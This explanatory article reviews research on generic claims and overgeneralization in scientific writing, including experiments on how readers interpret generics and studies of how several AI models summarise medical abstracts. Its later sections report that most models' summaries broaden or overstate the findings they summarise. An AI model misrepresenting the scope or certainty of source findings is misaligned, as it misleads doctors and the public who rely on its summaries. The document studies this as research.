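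The number of countries that studies recruited from doesn't explain the pattern. The median study in both the *BMJ* and *JAMA* recruited from a single country, yet the *BMJ* had nearly six times *JAMA*'s share of articles with generics. *NEJM* had the most international studies, with a median of three countries, and ranked third in its share of articles with generics. The reviewers didn't separate the instructions from other differences between the journals, including their article formats, authors and editors.

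According to Mcnulty, Callanan wants psychologists to use the past tense too, describing what participants did and keeping broad generalizations for reviews of many studies. But the past tense is a limited remedy, because an author or copy-editor can change "reduces" to "reduced" without reconsidering which patients the result covers, and the article would still count as more careful under the coding rules.

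### Do scientists generalize automatically?

Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* (2022) that scientists have an automatic tendency to extend results from a sample to a larger population. On their account, this tendency often leads scientists to unintentionally draw conclusions that the evidence can't support.

This resembles Leslie's view that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, but applies it to scientists, whose training is supposed to protect them from overgeneralizing. It also goes against what Peters and colleagues describe as a common assumption in the philosophy of science, that unreflective "default inferences" from samples to populations are at odds with how scientists work. They base their argument on existing findings from across the cognitive sciences. If they are right, the usual remedies for overgeneralization won't be enough,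 and scientists will also need training against the bias itself.

Of the medical articles, 335 acknowledged limits on how far their results would generalize, and 52% of those made a generalized claim anyway. Among the other 198, the share was 56%. In experimental philosophy, the corresponding shares were 63% and 74%. Neither difference was statistically reliable. One philosophy article said that its results couldn't be generalized because all the participants were American, but then presented the data as evidence that "people" find free will incompatible with determinism.

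A bias would explain such contradictions, but so would ordinary writing habits. Authors know that a paper needs a limitations paragraph and a clear message in the conclusion, and they may write each to suit its purpose, perhaps fully aware that the two don't match.

Articles with broad claims didn't have larger samples than the others, which the medical reviewers also take as a sign of hasty generalization. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because investigators usually choose a trial's size according to the effect they expect, and a small effect needs more patients. A trial may therefore include 10,000 people because the expected benefit is slight, which is little reason to state the result more broadly. Other results from the same review suggest deliberation. Reasons why the results might extend to other people appeared in 27% of articles with generalized claims, compared with 18%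 of the rest. Still, 27% is low, and only 10% included reasons that applied to patients in other countries.

Word limits are a simpler explanation, but only a partial one. They fit the higher share of generics in highlights, and DeJesus adds that generics suit the usual advice to write actively and concisely. A tight limit gives authors a reason to cut "some" or "under certain circumstances", but not to change "were" to "are" in "people with dysphoria were less sensitive". That change saves no words, yet it is enough by itself to make such a sentence generic.

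Incentives could account for both. The 2019 team mentions that researchers may want to reach broad audiences and appeal to funding agencies, and in its later experiments readers rated generic summaries as more important. It is less clear whether generics bring more citations. In the medical review, articles with generics were cited about as often as articles without them. Articles with generalized claims of any kind were cited slightly more overall, but the link was clear in only one of the four journals, *NEJM*. Experimental philosophers who made unrestricted claims did receive more citations, though the correlation was weak (0.17). These figures don't rule out incentives, because authors may generalize in the hope of citations they mostly don't get. A correlation could also arise because researchers with important and well-supported results both state them broadly and get cited more.

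The gap between *JAMA* (12%) and *The Lancet* (77%) is the hardest finding to explain by bias alone. Medical researchers presumably think in much the same way whichever journal they submit to, so an automatic tendency to generalize can't by itself account for the difference. That tendency could still affect manuscripts at both journals if *JAMA*'s editors remove the generics before publication. Most plausibly, journals strongly influence how many generics reach print, whatever produces them in the first draft. Comparing submitted manuscripts with the published versions, or following the same authors across journals, would test this. The counts so far cover only published text.

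Wang and Yu (2025) found a similar pattern in causal wording. In *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, they used a trained classifier to sort the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts into causal and correlational. In an observational study, the investigators don't decide who gets a treatment, so a difference in outcomes may have some other cause. A causal claim needn't be generic, but writing "lowers" instead of "is associated with" is a similar decision about how much to claim.

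Wang and Yu found that the use of causal conclusions varied a good deal between groups of scientists, even after adjusting for topic, study design and journal. Causal conclusions were less common in papers by larger teams, in higher-ranked journals, and among authors who had published more observational studies. Wang and Yu estimated that the odds of a causal conclusion were about 1.8 times as high for authors from Italy as for authors from the United States. Such variation would be unexpected if every scientist overstated results by the same automatic process, but an automatic tendency could still exist if experience and co-authors help to restrain it.

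Authors also adjusted their wording to the design of the study. Cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one time and so often can't show which of two things came first, had 28% lower odds of a causal conclusion than studies without that label. The medical reviewers had found no link between wording and sample size, but study design is a better guide to the strength of evidence for a cause. Wang and Yu didn't assess whether any particular causal claim was justified. They also grouped "may cause" with the correlational claims, whereas the medical reviewers left hedged claims among the generalized ones, so a cautious author would look more restrained in Wang and Yu's data.

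Lemeire doubts that a bias is needed to explain the habit, because scientists may choose generics for what they communicate. On Lemeire's theory, a scientific generic such as "Ks are F" means that F is one of the properties that make K a useful category for the science in question. The requirements for this differ between disciplines. "Americans overestimate social class mobility" was the title of a paper that compared Americans' average estimate with the true level. Other social scientists read it as a claim about that average, not about how many individuals overestimate. "Sound waves carry gravitational mass", from theoretical physics, applies to every sound wave.

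If this is right, some of the generics in these counts are accurate in the language of their field, so the counts don't show how many are unjustified. Lemeire accepts that the practice is risky because authors can be wrong about what their readers already know. Someone outside social science could easily take the title about Americans to mean that nearly every American makes the mistake.

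## What do readers conclude when a finding is stated as a generic?

Readers expect a finding stated as a generic to apply to slightly more people than the same finding with "some" added. Experiments have had mixed results on whether a generic also seems broader than a past-tense version. In the most detailed experiment, the generic did seem broader, but the effect was about three times as large for psychologists as for laypeople, and close to zero for two chatbots that answered the same questions.

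### Journal summaries and news headlines

DeJesus, Callanan and their colleagues report that, across three studies, readers judged findings more important when they were stated as generics. The researchers had first counted generics in psychology journals, then showed research summaries to 1,578 online participants and college students. For example, they compared the generic claim that people with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information with a more specific version, which said that "some people with dysphoria were less sensitive" to it "under certain circumstances".

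The specific version adds a quantifier, the past tense and a condition, so this comparison can't show which of them matters. Changing only the tense seems to have less effect. Clelland and Haigh, in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025), point out that experiments 3a to 3d in the earlier work found no difference in importance between generic and past-tense summaries. The difference reappeared in experiment 4a, where participants chose the more important of two versions of the same summary. Readers also found generics more generalizable and more conclusive than other wordings, but only in some circumstances.

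DeJesus and colleagues also tested generics with an introductory phrase. According to Peters and colleagues' 2026 work on how readers interpret generics, claims with "shows" or "demonstrates" often seemed at least as strong as bare generics, while claims with "might" or "suggests" tended to seem weaker. Mentioning the study therefore doesn't automatically make a claim more cautious.

Clelland and Haigh tested whether the same effects occur in news for the public. They took 18 real health headlines, such as "Stroke Patients Recover Arm Use With Virtual Reality", and wrote two more versions of each, one in the past tense and one about "some" patients. Each of 101 adults read all 18 headlines once, six in each form, and answered four questions about each headline.

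| Average answer | Generic | Past tense | "Some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the finding (0 to 7) | 5.43 | 5.54 | 5.27 |
| Likelihood that it extends to people from diverse backgrounds (0 to 7) | 4.84 | 4.86 | 4.72 |
| Guess at the study's size (seven bands) | 4.14 | 4.11 | 3.96 |
| Share of the group who would benefit | 54.2% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

Adding "some" lowered readers' ratings of importance, their guesses at the study's size and the share of people they expected to benefit. The differences were small. The guesses at size were all near the fourth band (101 to 250 people), and "some" moved them by less than a fifth of a band. For diversity, no two wordings differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons.

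The past tense made no reliable difference to any of the four answers. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval for its effect on the expected share from about 1.4 points lower to 2.9 points higher, so a large reduction is unlikely. Clelland and Haigh conclude that writers who want to convey limits need to say outright that a finding doesn't apply to everyone.

The 54% is far below the 95% that people guess for lorches, so readers evidently don't assume that a treatment works for nearly everyone. But adding "some" does little to correct overestimates. If virtual reality helped only 20% of stroke patients, readers of the generic would overestimate that share by about 34 points on these averages, and readers of the version with "some" by 30. Clelland and Haigh didn't test a headline that gave the actual percentage, which is the comparison most relevant to summaries that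 leave the percentage out.

### Laypeople, experts and chatbots

Peters and colleagues used conclusions from journal articles instead of headlines. A psychologist and a biomedical expert each picked nine conclusions from their own field, including "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." The researchers wrote three versions of each conclusion, one as a generic, one in the past tense, and one with a hedge. A third of the hedged versions used "might" and the rest used "the study suggests that". Every participant rated all 18 conclusions, six in each wording.

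The participants were 192 laypeople with at most a bachelor's degree and 240 experts with graduate or professional degrees. The researchers also gave the survey to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 through the models' public websites, collecting 50 sets of responses from each.

All of them rated each conclusion on three five-point scales. Generalizability ranged from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Credibility was how believable the conclusion seemed, and impact was how likely the participant was to engage with it further, such as by sharing it or reading more. This table shows the average change in rating when a generic was reworded, with people and models pooled.

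| Wording | Generalizability | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

All six changes are statistically significant, but only the two for generalizability are sizeable. Based on the published variance estimates, −0.36 is about a third of a standard deviation and +0.05 is about a twentieth. The past tense therefore made claims seem noticeably narrower but barely more credible.

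The groups differed from one another by more than that. The next table shows how much each group's ratings differed from laypeople's, with brackets around differences that aren't statistically significant.

| Group | Generalizability | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists (136) | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Biomedical researchers (65) | −0.48 | −0.24 | (−0.17) |
| Other scientists (20) | (−0.23) | (−0.12) | (−0.16) |
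| Other experts (19) | (+0.04) | (0.00) | (−0.04) |
| ChatGPT-5 (50 responses) | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (50 responses) | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Experts in the two relevant fields were more sceptical than laypeople, and both models were less sceptical than laypeople. The biggest gap was in credibility, which ChatGPT-5 rated one point higher than laypeople did on a five-point scale. Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give higher ratings than the models. The results for the two smallest groups are too uncertain to show that experts in other fields respond like laypeople.

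### Did the models rate past-tense claims as broader?

The published numbers don't support Peters and colleagues' statement that LLMs "adjusted" their generalizability ratings "upward" when a generic was put in the past tense. Such a change would mean, oddly, that the models rated "statins reduced" as applying more widely than "statins reduce". Peters and colleagues also report that experts lowered their ratings more than laypeople did.

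The claim comes from interaction terms, which compare one group's change with another's. The terms for the past tense were +0.20 for ChatGPT-5 and +0.28 for DeepSeek. A term of +0.20 means ChatGPT-5's change was 0.20 higher than laypeople's, so if laypeople's ratings fell by 0.25, ChatGPT-5's fell by 0.05.

Laypeople's change can be estimated from the other figures. The overall change of −0.36 is an average across all groups, weighted by each group's number of ratings. The interaction terms, weighted the same way, average about −0.11. Subtracting that average from the overall change gives about −0.25 for laypeople, and adding each other group's interaction term to −0.25 gives that group's change. The results here are rounded to the nearest 0.05.

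| Group | Generic to past tense | Generic to hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Psychologists | −0.75 | −0.40 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| ChatGPT-5 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.05 | −0.20 |

Tense hardly changed the models' ratings, but hedges lowered them about as much as they lowered laypeople's. Because the models supplied about a fifth of all the ratings, including them pulled the overall effect of tense towards zero. For people alone, the past tense lowered perceived generalizability by about 0.45.

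The same method changes the finding about credibility. Laypeople found past-tense claims and generics about equally credible, while psychologists rated past-tense claims about 0.1 higher and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.2 higher. Peters and colleagues suggest that science communicators needn't worry that past-tense statements are less persuasive. That seems right, but any gain in credibility would be among expert readers.

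The differences between groups probably need correcting as well. Peters and colleagues present them as differences in how the groups rated generics, with a gap of 0.32 between psychologists and laypeople. However, compared with their ratings of generics, psychologists' ratings fell 0.49 further than laypeople's in the past tense and 0.17 further with a hedge. If the gap on generics were 0.32, the average gap over the three wordings would be 0.54. But the researchers' simpler analysis, which estimates this average, also gave 0.32. Both figures are therefore most likely averages, which would make psychologists' gap on generics alone only about 0.10.

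A further analysis in the supplement, which covers only experts' ratings of generics, fits this reading. Peters and colleagues report averages there that put biomedical researchers about 0.25 below psychologists. The corrected figures imply a difference of 0.26, and the uncorrected figures imply 0.16. The match isn't conclusive, because the supplementary analysis also adjusted for research experience.

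If the correction is right, psychologists rated generics as almost as widely applicable as laypeople did. The two groups differed mainly on the past tense, by about 0.6. Biomedical researchers gave both wordings lower ratings. The models still rated generics higher than laypeople did, by about 0.2 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.4 for DeepSeek.

Peters and colleagues compare two explanations of the experts' ratings. On the common ground account, scientists assume that their colleagues know the limits of any study, so they read a generic as if it were already hedged. Adding a hedge or using the past tense should therefore change their ratings little. On the epistemic vigilance account, scientists notice how broad a generic is and rate it lower for overreaching, and they take restricted wordings more literally. Experts reacted more strongly to wording than laypeople did, which counts against the common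 ground account and supports the vigilance account.

The corrected figures suggest that psychologists read generics as broad claims, much as laypeople did, but believed them less. They seem to have taken the past tense to restrict a claim to the people studied, perhaps because they learned that usage from journals. Psychologists rated psychological generics as less generalizable than biomedical ones (3.01 against 3.34), but biomedical researchers didn't mark down generics from their own field, so vigilance about one's own field doesn't explain everything. Psychology's well-known failures to replicate results could make both groups wary of it.

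### Why the studies disagree about tense

Clelland and Haigh found that the past tense had no effect on lay readers, but laypeople in the 2026 study rated past-tense findings about a quarter of a point lower for generalizability. Peters and colleagues suggest that they found an effect because they also tested experts. Experts do account for much of the overall effect, but including them doesn't explain the effect among laypeople.

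Clelland and Haigh suggest that readers notice tense only when they see the two forms close together. This would explain why the effect reappeared in experiment 4a of the earlier work, but it can't easily explain the disagreement with Peters and colleagues, because participants in both studies saw a mixture of wordings but never two versions of the same finding.

The questions may matter more. A scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people" draws attention to the contrast between a sample and everyone else, and the past tense tends to signal that same contrast. Clelland and Haigh instead asked what percentage of stroke patients would recover arm use. A reader can decide that "recovered" describes the patients in one study and still expect the treatment to work equally well for others. Headlines also differ from journal conclusions, and news readers may attach little meaning to a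 headline's tense. Asking the same readers both questions about the same sentences would separate these explanations.

If a model changes only "was" to "is" in a summary, an expert reader may well take the finding more broadly. A lay reader may not, because many laypeople already generalize from the past-tense version. Keeping the past tense is more faithful to the source, but it does little to stop the public from overgeneralizing.

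### Which wording people and models chose

At the end of the survey, Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect of an unnamed treatment, "XYZ". The table excludes the 87 people who had no view.

| Wording | People (345) | ChatGPT-5 (50) | DeepSeek-V3.1 (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XYZ "is" an effective treatment | 6% | 52% | 4% |
| "This study suggests that" it is | 64% | 48% | 56% |
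| It "might be" | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| It "was" | 16% | 0% | 40% |
| More than one of these | 3% | 0% | 0% |

ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic far more often than people did, but about as often as it chose "this study suggests" (26 responses to 24). DeepSeek almost never chose the generic and chose the past tense more than twice as often as people did.

People often called the generic overconfident. The reasons ChatGPT-5 gave in its favour were that it is direct and "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". Some people liked the past tense because it lets readers judge how far a finding extends. Others worried that it would restrict the finding to the participants or suggest that the treatment had stopped working. One person objected to "might" because a writer could say that something "might" work without doing a study.

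Peters and colleagues suggest that models may overuse generics in summaries because they overrate how credible generics are. ChatGPT-5 fits this explanation, since it gave the highest credibility ratings and chose the most generics. DeepSeek doesn't fit well. It rated the conclusions much more credible than laypeople did, and more generalizable than ChatGPT-5 did, yet it chose the generic in only two of 50 responses. A model's rating of a claim is evidently a poor predictor of the wording it will choose, and neither the rating task nor the wording task involved summarising.

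The human answers are similarly puzzling. Most people chose "this study suggests", although hedged claims scored lower on credibility than generics. Peters and colleagues attribute the low scores to the versions with "might". But "might" appeared in only a third of the hedged sentences, so it would have had to lower credibility by about 0.4 by itself to explain the whole difference. People may also choose the wording they consider most honest, knowing it is less persuasive.

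### Ratings, beliefs and decisions

Because the 18 conclusions were about real findings, participants could draw on what they already knew. Someone who knows the evidence on statins may rate the conclusion about them highly however it is worded. Prior knowledge can't easily explain the effects of wording, because every conclusion appeared in all three forms, but it could explain some of the gaps between groups. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge or a scientific consensus, and in those cases a higher rating than a layperson's may be the more accurate one. Peters and colleagues didn't measure how familiar participants were with each finding.

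A few of the conclusions also fit the scale poorly. "Parental phubbing happens when parents ignore their children due to excessive smartphone use" is closer to a definition than a result. Another is about a polio vaccine in newborn infants, and a reader who takes "all people" literally would have to rate it low however well established it was.

The 50 responses from each model are repeated outputs of one system, so they aren't comparable to responses from 50 people. They show how consistently that version answers, and collecting more of them wouldn't reveal how other models behave. The study tested only two models, both from 2025, but its statistical analysis treats each response as a separate participant, which makes the results look more general than they are.

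It is also unclear what the generalizability ratings measure. A participant who marks "all people" may believe that the finding applies to everyone, or may only be reporting that this is what the sentence means. Peters and colleagues reply that if people were responding only to how broad a sentence sounds, generics would not have scored higher than past-tense sentences on generalizability but lower on credibility. But we would expect the same pattern if participants used the first rating to report how broad the claim is and the second to report whether they believed it, because a broader claim is easier to doubt. The researchers acknowledge that their questions didn't separate what participants believed from how they interpreted the sentence.

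Clelland and Haigh asked what share of patients would benefit, which comes closer to measuring belief than the generalizability ratings do. Wording had little effect on the answers. "Some" lowered them by 4 points, and the past tense didn't lower them at all. The generalizability ratings may therefore overstate how much a generic changes what people believe about a treatment.

None of these experiments measured a decision or an action. The impact scale is the closest measure, but it records what people say they would probably do, and wording changed scores by less than a tenth of a point. Clelland and Haigh suggest testing whether people become more likely to accept a medication or change how they live when they read about the benefits in generic terms. They also suggest testing findings about harm, since all their headlines reported benefits. A reader who overgeneralizes from "X harms Y"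 might give up a treatment that would have helped.

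## Do model summaries make broader claims than the papers they summarise?

Model summaries of medical research usually make broader claims than the papers, at least for models from 2024 and early 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee found generalized claims in 20 of 100 abstracts from leading medical journals. When ten models summarised the same abstracts, the number of summaries with such claims ranged from 19 for Claude 2 to 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. For abstracts from general science journals, the number barely changed with the four models they tested. As of December 2026, nobody has published a repeat of the experiment on newer models.

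### The experiment

Peters and Chin-Yee collected the 25 most recent research abstracts, as of December 2023, from each of four medical journals (*The Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *NEJM* and *JAMA*) and four other journals (*Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*). They also collected 100 full articles on clinical studies, 25 from each medical journal.

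The ten models were four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4.5), two from Meta (LLaMA 2 70B and LLaMA 3.3 70B), three from Anthropic (Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and DeepSeek's chatbot. The researchers used some through an API and others through the public websites. They varied the prompt and temperature, repeated runs, and collected 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The counts below come from the simplest prompt, which only asked for a summary. A prompt that warned against inaccuracies made generalized claims more common, and a temperature of zero made them less common.

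Two experts in corpus analysis and science communication read every text and classified it as generalized if its claims about results included a generic, a present-tense generalization or a recommendation. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch urges caution about the conclusions but credits the researchers with defining overgeneralization precisely.

A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, coded 100 texts by the same rules. Agreement was high, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95. Peters and Chin-Yee describe only this coder as blind, so the two main coders may have known each text's source. The high agreement makes serious bias unlikely, though the blind check covered only about 2% of the texts.

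### Medical abstracts

The table gives the results for the six newer models, tested in March 2025. An abstract counts as broadened if it had no generalized claim but its summary did, and as narrowed if the reverse happened.

| Model | Summaries with a generalized claim (of 100) | Abstracts broadened (of 80) | Abstracts narrowed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 3 |
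| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 3 |

Peters and Chin-Yee note that broadening was far more frequent than narrowing. The raw counts exaggerate the difference, because only 20 abstracts could be narrowed. The other 80 had no generalized claim to remove, so they could only be broadened. ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of those 80 and narrowed 15% of the 20, so its errors were clearly biased towards broadening. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the shares were 18% and 15%. A model that changed the scope of 15% of abstracts at random would broaden 12 and narrow 3, which is very close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results. Claude's summaries were still broader overall than the abstracts, but they are weak evidence of a bias towards broad claims.

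Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to make generalized claims. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press statement from Peters's employer, Utrecht University, repeats the figure. The six include ChatGPT-4.5, with 41 generalized summaries, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 40. ChatGPT-4.5 seems to have been included by mistake. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, was 0.047, but the researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis because they were running several, and only five models met it.

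The finding that Claude's summaries "did not significantly differ" from the originals also needs careful interpretation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the published estimate is compatible with anything from no increase in generalized claims to a large one. The paired counts are more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 abstracts and narrowed 2. If its summaries were no more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalized claim, those counts should be roughly equal, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. This is evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did tend to broaden claims, though it did so in fewer abstracts than most of the other models.

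### What an odds ratio of 39 means

Peters and Chin-Yee write that the tendency to generalize rose to 9 times for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times for LLaMA 3.3 70B. These figures are odds ratios, so they don't mean that LLaMA produced 39 times as many generalized texts. Starting from 20 generalized abstracts, that would be 780 generalized summaries, which is more than the total of 100.

The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Among the medical abstracts, 20 were generalized and 80 weren't, so the odds were 20/80, or 0.25. For LLaMA's summaries they were 89/11, or about 8.1. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

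`(89/11) ÷ (20/80) = 8.1 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 32`

The published figure of 39 is much larger than the ratio of the raw shares because it comes from a regression that also accounts for prompts, temperatures and repeat runs.

| Model | Generalized summaries | Ratio of shares (to 20%) | Odds ratio from these counts | Published odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 4.5 | 32 | 39 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 3.3 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
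| DeepSeek | 46% | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of proportions when an event is rare, but becomes much larger when the event is common, because odds are calculated by dividing by the number of texts without the event, which shrinks towards zero. If 95 in every 100 of LLaMA's summaries were generalized instead of 89, its odds ratio would rise from 32 to 76. The increase from 20 to 89 in every 100 is a better guide to the size of the problem than either version of the odds ratio.

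### General science abstracts

Of the 200 abstracts, 108 contained a generalized claim. These were 20 medical abstracts and 88 of the 100 general science abstracts. A model's summaries could therefore raise the general science count by at most 12.

Peters and Chin-Yee gave the general science abstracts only to the four older models. Each model's general science count is its total minus its medical count.

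| Text | Medical, generalized (of 100) | General science, generalized (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 91 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | 83 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | 86 |

In medicine, GPT-4 Turbo produced 30 more generalized summaries than there were generalized originals, and LLaMA 2 produced 31 more. In general science, GPT-4 Turbo produced three more, and LLaMA 2 produced slightly fewer. Across both sets, LLaMA 2 broadened 43 abstracts and narrowed 17, while Claude 2 broadened 10 and narrowed 13.

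The study's best-known result, that three newer models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, therefore applies only to medical abstracts. It is probably a poor guide to how often the same models would change the classification of a *Nature* abstract, because *Nature* abstracts usually make a general claim already and medical abstracts do so less often.

Even if many abstracts already contain generalized claims, their summaries can still be broader. A summary can drop a condition from a present-tense claim, or add a generic when the abstract already made another general claim elsewhere. The breakdown by type of change, available for the four older models, includes examples. GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics into its summaries of 51 abstracts that had none, but only 41 abstracts count as broadened, so at least 10 of the 51 must already have contained some other generalized claim.

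In the same breakdown, the four older models together removed a recommendation in 30 cases and added one in 19. For each model, the number of abstracts whose summaries shifted from past to present tense equalled the number the researchers counted as broadened. The overall score for these models therefore mostly measures tense, which experiments suggest matters more to expert readers than to the public.

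### Comparison with summaries by experts

Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether human writers broaden findings as often as models do, which would mean the problem isn't specific to models. They used the 100 full medical articles, each of which already had a summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, the digest for practising doctors, and collected six sets of model summaries of them. Four sets came from GPT-4 Turbo, one through the programming interface and three through the ChatGPT website, and one each came from ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The prompt also asked for a title, because *Journal Watch* summaries have one.

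The models' summaries contained generalized claims reliably more often than the articles did, while the *Journal Watch* summaries didn't differ reliably from the articles. The odds that a model's summary contained a generalized claim were 4.85 times the odds for a *Journal Watch* summary (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

Utrecht University describes this as chatbots being nearly five times as likely to generalize, which again treats an odds ratio as a ratio of shares. The 2024 review of medical research found generics in 48% of a larger set of *Journal Watch* summaries. Starting from 48%, an odds ratio of 4.85 would bring the share to about 82%, which is 1.7 times as high and still a large difference. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human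 experts to oversimplify, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. But the comparison with experts used only 600 model summaries, none of them from Llama.

The single figure also conceals large differences. These are the published results for each set, converted to odds ratios.

| Model summaries | Odds ratio against *Journal Watch* |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, programming interface | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT-4, first run | 3.5 |
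| ChatGPT-4, second run | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT-4, third run | 6.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 29 |

DeepSeek generalized less than ChatGPT-4o when summarising abstracts but had the higher estimate here, so a model's rank on short texts may not hold for long ones. The estimates are rough, though, and DeepSeek's could plausibly be from about 9 to 99. The three ChatGPT-4 runs used the same articles, but the highest odds ratio was twice the lowest. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant effect of retesting on abstracts, but this spread is a reason to be cautious about small differences between models that they ran once.

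*Journal Watch* is a demanding comparison because its writers are specialists addressing other specialists, and they have less reason to promote a finding than a university press office does. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge this and add that they didn't ask the models to write as experts. A chatbot told only to "summarise this" may write for a general reader, which could explain some of the gap. Length could also contribute, and the analysis doesn't adjust for it. The result supports preferring *Journal Watch* to these chatbots when a doctor wants a summary that preserves a trial's scope, but it doesn't show that chatbots generalize more than human writers as a whole.

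The limited evidence on journalists doesn't favour models either, though journalists would seem an easier standard to meet. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) applied trained classifiers to 1.1 million pairs of findings from papers and news. Journalists tended to tone down the certainty and strength of findings from abstracts, but overstated those from limitations sections. A comparison based on abstracts could therefore make journalists look more careful than one based on whole papers would.

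Belem and colleagues asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers as if for *The New York Times*. The rewrites changed the certainty of the finding in 44% to 75% of cases, compared with 24% for existing news versions of the same findings written by people. Belem and colleagues don't treat this as a controlled test, because the journalists hadn't worked under the same instructions and may have known more about each study. The comparison also measured changes in certainty rather than in the scope of the claims.

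### Did newer models do worse?

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to generalize more than older ones. Live Science went further in its headline, calling the newest models "especially guilty". But the most recent model in the study, ChatGPT-4.5, generalized less often than GPT-4 Turbo, which was released more than a year earlier.

Arranging the medical results by developer gives a clearer view of the trend.

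| Developer | Generalized summaries of 100 medical abstracts, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34, GPT-4 Turbo 50, ChatGPT-4o 65, ChatGPT-4.5 41 |
| Meta | LLaMA 2 70B 51, LLaMA 3.3 70B 89 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 19, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40 |
| DeepSeek | 46 (one model tested) |

Claude's counts were low, but they doubled between Claude 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude is usually cited as an exception, and Peters and Chin-Yee call its good performance consistent across older and newer versions, but only its low level of generalization is exceptional. ChatGPT-4.5 is the only model that clearly breaks the pattern of newer versions generalizing more than older ones in the same family. DeepSeek has no earlier version for comparison, and with the simple prompt it generalized slightly less than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2.

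On average, the four older models produced 38.5 generalized summaries per 100, and the six newer ones produced 52. Without LLaMA 3.3, the newer average falls to about 45, so that model accounts for over half of the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each model's summaries with the original abstracts but did not report a direct test of older against newer models.

The researchers also accessed the older and newer models differently. The counts for the older models come from the programming interface at a temperature of 0.7, while all the newer models except LLaMA 3.3 ran on public websites with undisclosed settings. This could affect the comparison, since GPT-4 Turbo's odds ratio against *Journal Watch* was 2.1 through the interface and between 3.2 and 6.5 through the website. On abstracts, however, the researchers found no significant difference between website settings and a temperature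 of 0.7. Access can't explain the jump from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3, because both ran through the interface.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that ChatGPT-4.5 did better because OpenAI had released it as a "research preview" and was still developing it. The sample included only one preview model, so we can't separate the effect of preview status from anything else particular to ChatGPT-4.5. The evidence supports a rise in generalization within three model families up to late 2024 or early 2025, with a reversal in one of them, but it's a poor basis for predicting what later models do.

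### Tests of later models

Nobody has yet repeated the count of generalized claims using 2026 models' summaries of single papers. Peters and colleagues later tested ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but they asked them to rate conclusions and choose between wordings, not to summarise. Several other groups have tested recent models on papers, each measuring something different.

The closest test is by Belem and colleagues, who had five models paraphrase, simplify or summarise 500 academic abstracts from five disciplines. They used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to match the findings in each abstract with their counterparts in the new text and rate which version sounded more certain. Depending on the model, 11% to 23% of the findings sounded more certain in the new text and about 2% to 4% sounded less certain. GPT-5.4 mini's ratings agreed reasonably well with people's on single sentences, but the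 researchers haven't validated it to the same standard on whole abstracts, and they present these results as initial evidence.

Both studies tested LLaMA 3.3 70B, but their rankings are very different. In the earlier experiment, LLaMA 3.3 generalised the most and Claude the least. In the later one, LLaMA 3.3 raised the certainty of 12% of findings, the second-lowest rate among the five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 21%, 11 times as many as it lowered, which was the highest ratio of the five. This may be partly because Haiku is a smaller model than the Sonnets, but a model can also widen a claim while hedging it, as LLaMA 3.3 did in its enoxaparin summary. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science, but that advice may not apply to Claude's later or smaller models, or to keeping hedges intact.

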